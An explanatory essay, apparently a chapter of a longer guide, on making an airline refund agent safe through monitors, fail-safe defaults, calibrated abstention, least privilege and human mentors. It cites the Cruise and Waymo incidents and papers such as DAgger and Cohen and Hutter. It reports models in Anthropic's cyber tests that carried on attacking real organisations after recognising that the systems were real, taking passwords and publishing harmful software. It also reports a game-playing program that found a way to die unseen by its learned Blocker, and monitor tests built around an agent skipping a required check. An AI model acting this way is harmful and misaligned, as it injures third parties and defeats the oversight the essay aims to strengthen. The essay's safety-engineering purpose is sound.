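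The airline should base its monitoring of the refund agent mainly on payments, bookings and other actions that ordinary software can record. It can use the agent's reasoning to decide which unusual cases a clerk should read, and set the agent to reason for longer on expensive claims. It also needs to retest the monitor whenever the supplier changes the model. For example, it could give the agent 200 test requests while the document system is down, so that the agent can finish only by skipping a required check, and count how many violations the monitor flags.

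A well-behaved agent might break the rule only twice in those 200 requests, which is too few to judge the monitor by. Guan and colleagues suggest also testing whether monitors can identify harmless properties, such as which of several valid methods a model used. They found some evidence that results on these tests are related to how well monitors detect misbehaviour. The airline could ask the monitor which fare rule the agent applied and compare its answers with the log.

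## What should a system do when a check fails or it is unsure?

When a monitor blocks a payment, or the refund agent can't tell whether a claim is valid, a customer is still waiting for an answer. The agent then follows a fail-safe default, an action its designers chose in advance to do the least harm.

### Refusing unless a rule gives permission

The principle of fail-safe defaults, which comes from computer security, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule explicitly permits it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) list it among eight principles for designing systems that protect information. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

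They argue that staff find designers' mistakes sooner when the system refuses by default, even if designers make just as many. Suppose the airline lists ten types of ticket that the agent may refund, and forgets an eleventh. The agent turns away valid claims, customers complain, and somebody corrects the list. If the airline instead lists the tickets that the agent may not refund, and forgets one, the agent pays claims it shouldn't, and the customers who get the money have no reason to complain.

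This advantage disappears if customers mistake the default for a decision. Someone who reads "Your ticket is not refundable" may believe it and give up, and then nobody notices the mistake. The agent should instead tell the customer that it can't decide the claim and has passed it to a clerk.

### Stopping, locking and carrying on

Engineers distinguish between three kinds of design according to what they most need to protect when something fails:

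- **Fail-safe** designs protect people. On many trains, air pressure in a long pipe keeps the brakes off. If the pipe breaks, the pressure drops and the brakes come on.
- **Fail-secure** designs protect property or information. An electric lock on a vault stays locked when the power fails.
- **Fail-operational** designs keep working. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so several computers run its flight controls, and if one fails the others carry on.

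In these terms, Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe" default is really fail-secure, because a computer that refuses access is like a lock that stays shut. The two aims can conflict, since a locked door that keeps out thieves may also trap people in a fire. An emergency exit meets both aims, because it keeps outsiders from coming in but lets people inside get out in an emergency. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* uses it as a physical example of a fail-safe default.

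The airline also needs more than one kind of default. Payments should be fail-secure, so that no money leaves when a check fails. A passenger's existing ticket should be fail-operational, so that it stays valid whatever happens to the agent.

All these designs need a safe state, a condition that the system can stay in without causing harm. It has to meet three conditions:

1. The system can reach it from wherever it is when something goes wrong.
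2. The system can stay there until help comes.
3. Nobody who depends on the service comes to harm in the meantime.

A train that stops in a burning tunnel meets the first two conditions but not the third. Two incidents with driverless taxis in San Francisco show how hard it is to meet all three.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and ran over her, stopping less than two seconds later with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

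Exponent, an engineering firm, investigated the collision for Cruise, which filed the findings with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The taxi's software chose its response to a collision partly by where the impact was. This collision was frontal, so the taxi should have made an emergency stop. But just before the impact, the sensors used to locate the collision detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software recorded a side collision and told the taxi to pull over to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane and need not have moved, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place.

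The taxi therefore left a safe state to look for another. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that it started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, which gave remote staff no time to assess the situation. It was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash but doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. Exponent writes that an alert human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without finding out what.

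A different default stopped the taxi. The pedestrian's body was resisting the movement and making the wheels turn by different amounts, which the software treated as a malfunction. According to Koopman, the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise had ranked malfunctions by how much driving ability they left. After a minor one, a taxi could finish its shift. After worse ones it had to pull over, and if its main driving system failed completely it stopped in its lane. This is sensible, because a system that can do less needs a simpler default. But it depends on a correct diagnosis. In this crash the taxi misjudged what had happened even though it was working as its designers intended, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed.

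When the diagnosis is uncertain, designers can compare how much harm each possible mistake would do. A taxi that stays put when it could safely move blocks a lane for some minutes, while one that moves when it shouldn't may kill someone. If moving wrongly is 10,000 times as bad, the taxi should stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath is above one in 10,000. The chance is surely higher than that just after the taxi has hit something that might be a person.

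In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that a taxi with the updated version would have stayed where it was. It estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's vehicles had driven a little over five million miles in total. At the estimated rate, the chance of such a collision over that distance is about 5 to 40 per cent, so ordinary driving would probably not have exposed the problem. Designers have to test a default deliberately if the situation that triggers it is this rare.

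### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of rides, and that videos showed several standing in the street with hazard lights flashing.

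Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its taxis to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

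A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the taxis send 30. After half an hour, 300 taxis are waiting, and the next taxi to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

Stopping to ask is a good default for one taxi at one broken light. The taxi can stop and wait there while other drivers go round it. When hundreds of taxis do the same, the third condition fails, because other people, including fire and ambulance crews, need the streets. An article from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system treats each taxi as independent.

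Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they worked in smaller power cuts. It is now giving its taxis information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This probably helps with power cuts, but it also removes some of the caution. Waymo doesn't report how often the requests had prevented mistakes, how many taxis got stuck, or how long they were stuck.

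A rule to stop when in doubt is too simple even for cars. It would have been right for Cruise's taxi, which should have stayed where it was, but Waymo's taxis needed to get out of the way.

### When to say "I don't know"

A system that only answers questions has an easier safe state, because it can say that it doesn't know. Language models often guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for the birthday of one of the researchers and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

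They trace such guesses partly to a model's first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, are especially difficult because they follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

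Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but developers want high scores on standard tests, and most of these tests reward guessing. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine of them mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

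Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 300, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 60 right and 240 wrong. The usual scoring counts only correct answers, so the guesser beats the abstainer 760 to 700, even though it gave users 240 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention nothing, but a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If a model has probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

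c − (1 − c) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 per cent sure loses 0.2. Under this rule, the model that abstained on 300 questions keeps its 700 points, and the model that guessed drops to 40.

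The mathematics shows that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from this. Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under the new rule to find out. Their proposal also treats all errors as equally bad. They accept that a penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does, but consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on how the model is used.

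An airline knows how it will use its agent, so it can work out its own threshold. Suppose the agent saves $2 of a clerk's time whenever it correctly decides to pay a claim, and loses $400 whenever it pays one wrongly. If c is the probability that the agent is right, deciding alone is worthwhile only if 2c is greater than 400(1 − c), so the agent must be more than 99.5 per cent sure. For a mistake that costs $5,000, it must be 99.96 per cent sure. For one that costs $2, such as asking for a document twice, 50 per cent is enough.

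### Whether models keep to a threshold

A threshold is useful only if the model's confidence is accurate and the model acts on it. Rabanser and colleagues found that models are far too confident on airline tasks.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines whether models act on their confidence. In 1,000 trials where Gemma 27B was given no confidence threshold for answering, it tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39 per cent. That would be the right threshold if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.6 points, far less than the airline's loss from a wrong refund. When the researchers gave it a threshold, it abstained more as the threshold rose, but it gave too little weight to its confidence. Its confidence had to rise by about 15 percentage points to offset a rise of 10 in the threshold.

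These results are for one model, but they suggest that the airline shouldn't rely on an instruction such as "decide only if you are 99.5 per cent sure". Instead, it can use past claims to work out how often the agent is right at each level of confidence, then have ordinary software compare the agent's confidence with the threshold.

An agent can also abstain too much. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes a training method that aims to discourage unnecessary abstentions as well as wrong answers. The method estimates a model's confidence by averaging the probabilities of the pieces of text in its answer. This takes little compute because the model has to answer only once. But the average may also measure how predictable the wording is, and a model can express a false fare rule in very predictable words.

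If the agent falls below the threshold on 30 per cent of its 2,000 daily requests, clerks have to decide 600 of them, which takes 30 hours at three minutes each. Customers with valid claims also wait longer. The airline could reduce this work by lowering the threshold, but that would let through more wrong refunds. It would do better to find out which requests make the agent unsure and give it the information it lacks.

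### What an agent may do by default

An agent needs defaults for actions as well as answers. The simplest is to forbid every action that nobody has explicitly allowed. If the airline's engineers add a tool for issuing travel vouchers and forget to set the refund agent's permissions, the agent can't issue vouchers until somebody allows it to. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend giving every program only the privileges it needs for its job. The refund agent needs permission to refund the card used to buy the ticket, but not to send money to any other account.

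The order of the agent's actions matters too, because the agent may fail halfway through a task. To move a passenger to another flight, it should reserve the new seat before it cancels the old one. If it freezes in between, the passenger has two seats, and a clerk can release one. If it cancelled the old seat first and then froze, the passenger might have none. As a rule, the agent should start with the steps it can undo, and leave any it can't until everything else has worked.

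Permission should also expire. Suppose a clerk approves a refund for an unused ticket at 9 a.m., and the agent pays it at 5 p.m., after the customer has taken the flight. Saltzer and Schroeder say a system should check every access, and they are wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The payment software could therefore accept an approval for ten minutes and then require a new one. Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that withdrawing permission immediately can badly disrupt work in progress, while letting a user finish may be unacceptable. The airline can resolve this by checking the agent's permission before each step and making sure every step leaves the passenger with a valid ticket.

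Finally, the agent should stop when its monitor stops. If a monitor only sends alarms, silence may mean that all is well or that the monitor has crashed. The payment software could instead require a fresh signal from the monitor before it releases any money, just as a train needs air pressure to keep its brakes off. Simplex has a similar default, since its simple controller takes over if the complex one is late. The drawback is that the airline can't issue refunds while the monitor is down.

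### The test environments that weren't isolated

Developers often test agents in isolation from any real system. This is also a default, and it protects people only if the isolation is in place.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached a real organisation. In four of them, the model took data from the same organisation, including passwords or keys, and got into a database with several hundred rows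 of real records. In another, a model published harmful software that 15 real systems ran before it was taken down about an hour later.

The earliest incidents were in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident prompted it to look. The misconfiguration had left a connection open, so everything seemed to work. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of mistake. If the misconfiguration had instead blocked a connection that the tests needed, the tests would have failed and somebody would have investigated. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the organisations hadn't noticed either. The headline is misleading about the cause, because by Anthropic's account the connection was already open and no model deliberately tried to escape.

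The models' own judgement was not a dependable default. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was not. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic sees a possible sign of improvement in newer models, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

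Anthropic says checking every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Telling a model it has no internet access doesn't disconnect anything. Before each test of the airline's refund agent, engineers should use the test copy's own connection to try to pay one cent into an account the airline owns. If the payment goes through, the test must not start. They should repeat the attempt during the test, because someone may change the network after it begins.

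### Defaults for the refund agent

The airline can now decide what should happen in each situation. The payment and booking software should enforce these defaults so that they still apply if the agent fails.

| What goes wrong | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| The agent's confidence is below the threshold | The agent pays nothing, leaves the booking alone and tells the customer that a clerk will decide |
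| The software can't confirm that the fare rules are current | The agent stops deciding claims but still accepts them |
| The monitor sends no signal | The software stops all payments and cancellations |
| The agent freezes while moving a passenger to another flight | The passenger keeps both seats until a clerk releases one |
| A clerk's approval expires | The software asks for a new one before it pays |
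| An undecided request concerns a flight within 24 hours | The existing ticket stays valid and the request goes to the front of the clerks' queue |

A delay can harm customers even if the agent takes no action. If a fare rule sets a deadline for claims, the airline should use the day the customer wrote as the claim date, so that nobody loses a refund because the monitor was down. It should also tell customers how long they are likely to wait, since some may need the money to buy another ticket.

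These defaults will rarely take effect, so the airline has to trigger them on purpose. In the test system, engineers can switch off the monitor, withhold the fare rules or freeze the agent between two steps, then check what happens to the money and the tickets. They should also do this with several thousand requests at once, as might arrive after a storm, to find out how long customers with flights the next morning would wait for a clerk.

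## What does a human mentor add, and when can the system stop asking?

When the refund agent can't decide a request, it passes it to a clerk. The customer gets an answer, but the agent won't be able to decide the next request of that kind either unless it learns from what the clerk did. A clerk who teaches the agent is its mentor. Mentors can show a system how to do a task, correct its attempts, or act for it when it asks. A program already known to be safe can also be a mentor.

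### The child machine

In the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing also suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child.

Turing also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside the pupil, though still able to predict some of its behaviour. A clerk who corrects a language model is in much the same position.

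### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, an expert does a task and a program trains on the records until it chooses the same actions. The method's weakness is that a skilled expert rarely gets into difficulty, so the records hardly ever show how to get out of it.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how much harm this can do. Suppose a task has T steps, and the program has a probability ε of choosing wrongly in the situations the expert met. The expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε, rather than the Tε it would be if one mistake never led to another. This is because the program has T chances to make a first mistake, which can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it may get every remaining step wrong. For a 50-step rebooking with an ε of one in 1,000, that is 2.5 mistakes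 instead of 0.05.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert does the task, and the program learns to copy the expert.
2. The program does the task, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation it reached.
3. The program trains again on all the answers collected so far.
4. The program and the expert repeat steps 2 and 3.

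Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A program that only copied a human player's laps didn't improve with more laps, because most were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never fell off after 15.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. When the learner only copied the planner, Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them. With DAgger, Mario got stuck during training, and the planner's answers showed the learner how to get free.

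DAgger guarantees that mistakes grow roughly in proportion to T rather than T², but only if the expert could recover quickly from whatever the learner does wrong. If one mistake can ruin all the remaining steps, DAgger guarantees no more than plain imitation does. A kart that falls off the track is put back in the middle, but a passenger whose ticket the agent cancels may not get the seat back. The airline should therefore use DAgger only in a test system, where clerks can correct the agent's mistakes before they affect anyone.

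### Blocking mistakes during training

Some systems have to learn in the real world, where a human can intervene before a mistake takes effect. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this kind of intervention on programs that learned three Atari games by trial and error. The researchers chose an outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, one of them watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any action about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate these interventions and take over from the human.

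Without oversight, learning programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker prevented all of them in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it reduced the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, a factor of 50.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed badly. The learning program could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. After 16 million frames, it found a spot at the top of the screen where it could die without the Blocker intervening, probably because the Blocker's training had included no such death. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the human's 20,000 training examples. A Blocker trained on the corrected labels cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

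The researchers also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, but programs trained this way never stopped causing them. In Pong, even a program that had mastered the game kept forgetting how bad the catastrophe was and had to cause it again to relearn this. So although the human could stop watching after a few hours, the Blocker had to stay in place.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour by multiplying three numbers:

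time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of the catastrophe took a person about four and a half hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and an average of one attempt in every 166 observations. A program that had already learned to avoid the catastrophe would attempt it only once in about 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the danger is spread over many rooms, the estimated time is at least a year.

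These figures come from 2017 and from programs that started with no knowledge of their games. An agent built on a language model starts with far more knowledge and makes fewer obvious mistakes, so by this formula each example takes a person longer to find. If one refund decision in 10,000 is improper and a clerk needs three minutes to check each decision, finding 120 improper refunds takes 60,000 hours. The airline would do better to seek out the dangerous cases, as Saunders and colleagues also suggest, for instance by inventing requests likely to mislead the agent.

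Later methods changed who decides when the human steps in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two successors to DAgger. In HG-DAgger the supervisor chooses when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how novel and risky a situation is. People are bad at watching a system for long periods, and they don't have to if it can recognise when it needs help.

### An agent that assumes the worst

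Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that decides when to ask. It has a set of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get, given everything that has happened so far and what it does next. The agent gives each model a probability and updates it with every observation. At each step it does the following:

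1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed level β, such as 95 per cent.
2. For each plan, it calculates the expected reward under each of these models and keeps only the lowest figure.
3. It picks the plan whose lowest figure is highest.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world.
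5. If the mentor's figure beats its own by more than a random positive amount, or if its own figure is zero, it lets the mentor act. Otherwise it follows its plan.

Suppose a refund agent could merge two of a customer's bookings that look like duplicates. Under one world-model, with a probability of 70 per cent, merging is harmless and earns 0.9. Under a second, with a probability of 27 per cent, merging cancels a ticket the customer needs and earns 0.1. The other models share the remaining 3 per cent, so at a β of 95 per cent the agent ignores them. Leaving the bookings alone earns 0.5 under both main models. An agent that went by the average would merge, expecting about 0.68. The pessimistic agent leaves the bookings alone because the worst case for merging is 0.1 and the worst case for leaving them is 0.5.

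The agent may also ask the mentor. Suppose the mentor is a clerk who would phone the customer first, and the agent expects this to earn 0.9. The clerk's advantage is then 0.4. Cohen and Hutter suggest drawing the random amount evenly between 0 and 2, so the agent would ask 20 per cent of the time. It asks more often when the mentor might do much better, and always asks when every plan has a worst case of zero.

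Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's plan is worth at least as much as the mentor's and its probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If a mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and one earns twice as much as the other, the agent learns to favour the one that earns more.

Their safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event that has never happened before, although the mentor might. Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as a computer could recognise it within certain limits on time and memory.

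For each event, the proof uses a world-model, the "alarming model", that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, the alarming model predicts everything as well as the true model, so no evidence can make it less probable relative to the true model. If β is high enough to include the alarming model, any plan that would cause the event immediately has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

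The chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (initial probability of the alarming model)

If that initial probability is one in 10,000, limiting the risk to 1 per cent requires a β of 99.9999 per cent. An agent this pessimistic takes very improbable dangers seriously, so it will probably ask often at first. Cohen and Hutter point out that designers can improve matters by letting the mentor choose all the actions for a while, since this can make both the true model and the alarming one much more probable.

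However, all these results assume that the true world is one of the agent's world-models. Cohen and Hutter meet this condition by allowing an enormous set of models, which makes the calculations intractable. They can run the agent only with very simple sets of models, and offer it as an inspiration for practical approximations. The results on performance and asking also describe what happens as time goes to infinity, so an airline couldn't use them to calculate how many clerks it will need next year.

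### Staying safe for a million steps

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a simpler problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* and give rates. At each step the agent sees a case and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities over all the steps.

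An agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step multiply, so even tiny risks matter. An agent with a one in a million chance of catastrophe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a million steps. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total loss, or regret, to shrink towards zero, and they define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period minus the agent's.

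Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps grows if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help shrinks toward zero. This is true even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof uses rules with no overall pattern. Suppose cases fall evenly into 20,000 groups, and in each group one of two actions is right, independently of the other groups. Over a million steps the agent asks 10,000 times, so it learns the right action for at most half of the groups. In the rest it has to guess and is wrong half the time, so it takes at least 250,000 wrong actions. If each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 80,000, the agent has about a 4 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

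Real fare rules do have patterns, though. A clerk who explains the bereavement rule for flights to Paris has probably explained it for flights to Rome too. Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can succeed by exploiting such patterns, under two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough for standard methods to learn. The second, which they call local generalisation, is that similar cases call for similar actions. If the mentor's action was safe in one case, using it in another may add some risk, but no more than a constant times the distance between the cases.

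Their algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. On a small, random share of steps, it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weight of every policy that would have answered differently. On other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights and takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar case. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The random questions keep wrong actions rare, and the similarity check keeps those that do occur from being very dangerous.

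With this algorithm, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks fall towards zero as the number of steps grows. How fast they fall depends on n, the number of dimensions, or values needed to describe a case. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the regret after T steps scales as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps on which the agent asks scales as T^(−1/(4n+2)). For a million steps, or 500 days of the airline's requests, these formulas give the following figures.

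| Dimensions | Regret scales as | Share of steps on which the agent asks scales as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

These figures show how the limits scale and are not forecasts. The regret formula also contains the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million steps, so even 0.01 becomes 0.14 before multiplying by any constants. But the figures are based on worst-case upper limits, so a real agent may do better.

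Extra dimensions still greatly slow the fall in questions. Refund requests differ in ticket type, route, dates, passengers, reason and evidence, so ten dimensions may be an underestimate. If the agent asked about 72 per cent of a million requests, at three minutes each, clerks would spend 36,000 hours answering. Halving that share would take about four trillion times as many steps. The theorem therefore shows that such an agent can eventually stop asking, but this would take too long to be useful to an airline.

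### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 analysis evaluates the agent and the mentor on the same series of cases, and only on safety, so an agent that avoids catastrophe by doing almost nothing useful could score well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to settings where actions change which situations come next, some changes are permanent, and the agent also has to earn reward.

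The 2025 paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two doors, one leading permanently to Heaven and the other to Hell. Without help, an agent can find out which is which only by going through one. Some earlier definitions of success compare the agent with a good policy starting from the agent's current situation. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, because nothing it does there makes any difference. The paper includes Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee among these definitions. The paper's own definition starts the agent and the mentor from the same place, lets them act separately, and compares their total rewards.

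Under assumptions like those of 2024, the researchers prove that the agent's average loss of reward per step, compared with the mentor, falls towards zero, and so does its rate of asking. Both now scale as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Over a million steps with one dimension, that means the agent loses about 0.03 per step and asks on 3 per cent of steps. With ten dimensions, it loses 0.53 per step and asks on 53 per cent. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so a loss of 0.53 could be more than half of what the mentor earns. The theorem improves on the 2024 work mainly in what it covers, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting the agent with a stock of past cases could greatly reduce the number of questions. An airline with years of decided claims could easily supply one.

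### What the mentor has to be like

Matching the mentor is useful only if the mentor is safe. Suppose clerks wrongly cancel one ticket in 100,000 requests. They would have about a one in 22,000 chance of handling a million requests without a wrongful cancellation, and an agent that did equally badly would have no regret. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and write that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. A mentor's mistakes also matter in training. In Road Runner, correcting the human's labels removed 95 per cent of the remaining deaths.

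The mentor also has to answer in time. Saunders and colleagues had to slow their games down so the human could keep up. An airline needs enough clerks for the busiest hour after a storm, or requests will back up as they did for Waymo's taxis.

Someone can be good at a task without being good at spotting danger. Cohen and Hutter observe that people may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. This is a reason to prefer a mentor who acts when asked over one who watches and intervenes. A clerk can process a complicated rebooking by following a procedure that works, but if the clerk instead watches the agent do it in an unfamiliar order, they have to work out whether that order is safe.

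### Knowing when a case is new

The agent itself must recognise when a case is unlike those it has seen. Both papers by Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure the distance between cases accurately. The 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and calls building one a major open problem. The agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for such a detector, since models are often badly overconfident.

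Rules with sharp limits cause particular trouble. If customers have 90 days to claim, a request on day 90 is valid and an otherwise identical one on day 91 is not. An agent that measures distance in days will treat them as almost the same case and may copy the clerk's answer from one to the other. The 2025 paper discusses a similar example, in which the risk of cancer rises abruptly when a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 millimetres. It argues that a better description of the cases would place those on either side of the limit far apart. For the refund agent, that could mean recording whether the deadline has passed as well as the number of days. But somebody has to know about a limit to include it in the description, and an agent is most likely to need help with limits nobody has thought of.

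The 2024 and 2025 analyses also assume that the mentor's policy never changes. But airlines change their fare rules, and an agent that asks only about unfamiliar requests won't notice, because the requests look the same as before, so it needs the random questions too. Suppose a new rule affects 5 per cent of the airline's 2,000 daily requests, and the agent asks a clerk about a random 1 per cent of all requests. It has a 95 per cent chance of asking about at least one affected request within three days. By then it will have decided about 300 affected requests under the old rule. If the airline lets the random questions fall to zero, as the theorems allow, the agent might never learn about the new rule.

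### Giving independence in stages

People who train others usually choose a level of supervision between constant and none. Saunders and colleagues compare their overseer to the licensed driver who accompanies a learner. Trainee surgeons similarly operate under supervision before they operate alone, and they may be ready to do one operation alone long before another.

The airline can give its agent independence in the same way, separately for each type of request:

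| Stage | What the agent does | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records what it would decide | Decides without seeing the agent's answer |
| 2 | Proposes a decision | Approves or corrects it before any payment |
| 3 | Decides and pays, up to a limit | Handles larger sums and answers questions |
| 4 | Decides and pays | Answers questions and checks a random sample |

In the first stage, the clerk's decision is a fair test of the agent's because the clerk can't simply agree with it. By the rule of three, the agent must handle about 3,000 group bookings in a row without a mistake to show that it gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. At 100 a day, that takes a month. The limit for wrongful cancellations is far lower, so showing that the agent meets it takes three million requests. The agent should therefore become independent quickly on common requests where mistakes do little harm, but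 it may never become independent on rare, dangerous ones.

Robotics researchers are also beginning to automate the supervisor's job. *UniIntervene++* notes that in most systems of this kind a person still has to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and choose the correction. In its system, a second agent learns alongside the robot and decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, though a person can still take over as a backstop. This could save a lot of labour, but the first Road Runner Blocker was also a learned supervisor, and the program it supervised found a way around it.

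The comparison with drivers and surgeons is weakest when the software changes, because a new version of the agent is in effect a new driver. If the airline released a version every 30 days and sent each one back to the second stage, the agent would lose its independence on group bookings on the day it earned it. The airline can avoid this by first testing each new version on recent requests and sending it back only if it makes more mistakes than the old one.

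## How do separate checks add up to a case for relying on a system?

The airline has now tested its refund agent, set a monitor to watch the payments, chosen safe defaults and arranged for clerks to answer the agent's questions. Each misses some mistakes. The airline hopes that one method will catch what another misses, but this works only if they miss different mistakes.

### What a second check adds

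Suppose two programs check every refund before the airline pays it, and each misses 10 per cent of the improper ones. If their misses are independent, both programs miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each program's miss rate and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for programs that always miss the same refunds. With a correlation of 0.5, both programs miss 5.5 per cent. The second program catches 90 per cent of all improper refunds, but only 45 per cent of those that get past the first.

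An outdated page of fare rules can cause this, as a common source for several checks. But misses can be correlated even when the programs share nothing, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose a tenth of improper refunds rest on skilfully forged documents. Each program misses 73 per cent of these and 3 per cent of the rest, which still averages 10 per cent. Even if the programs fail independently within each group, both miss

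0.1 × 0.73² + 0.9 × 0.03² = 5.4 per cent

A third program of the same kind would reduce this to 3.9 per cent. If all misses were independent, three programs together would miss only 0.1 per cent.

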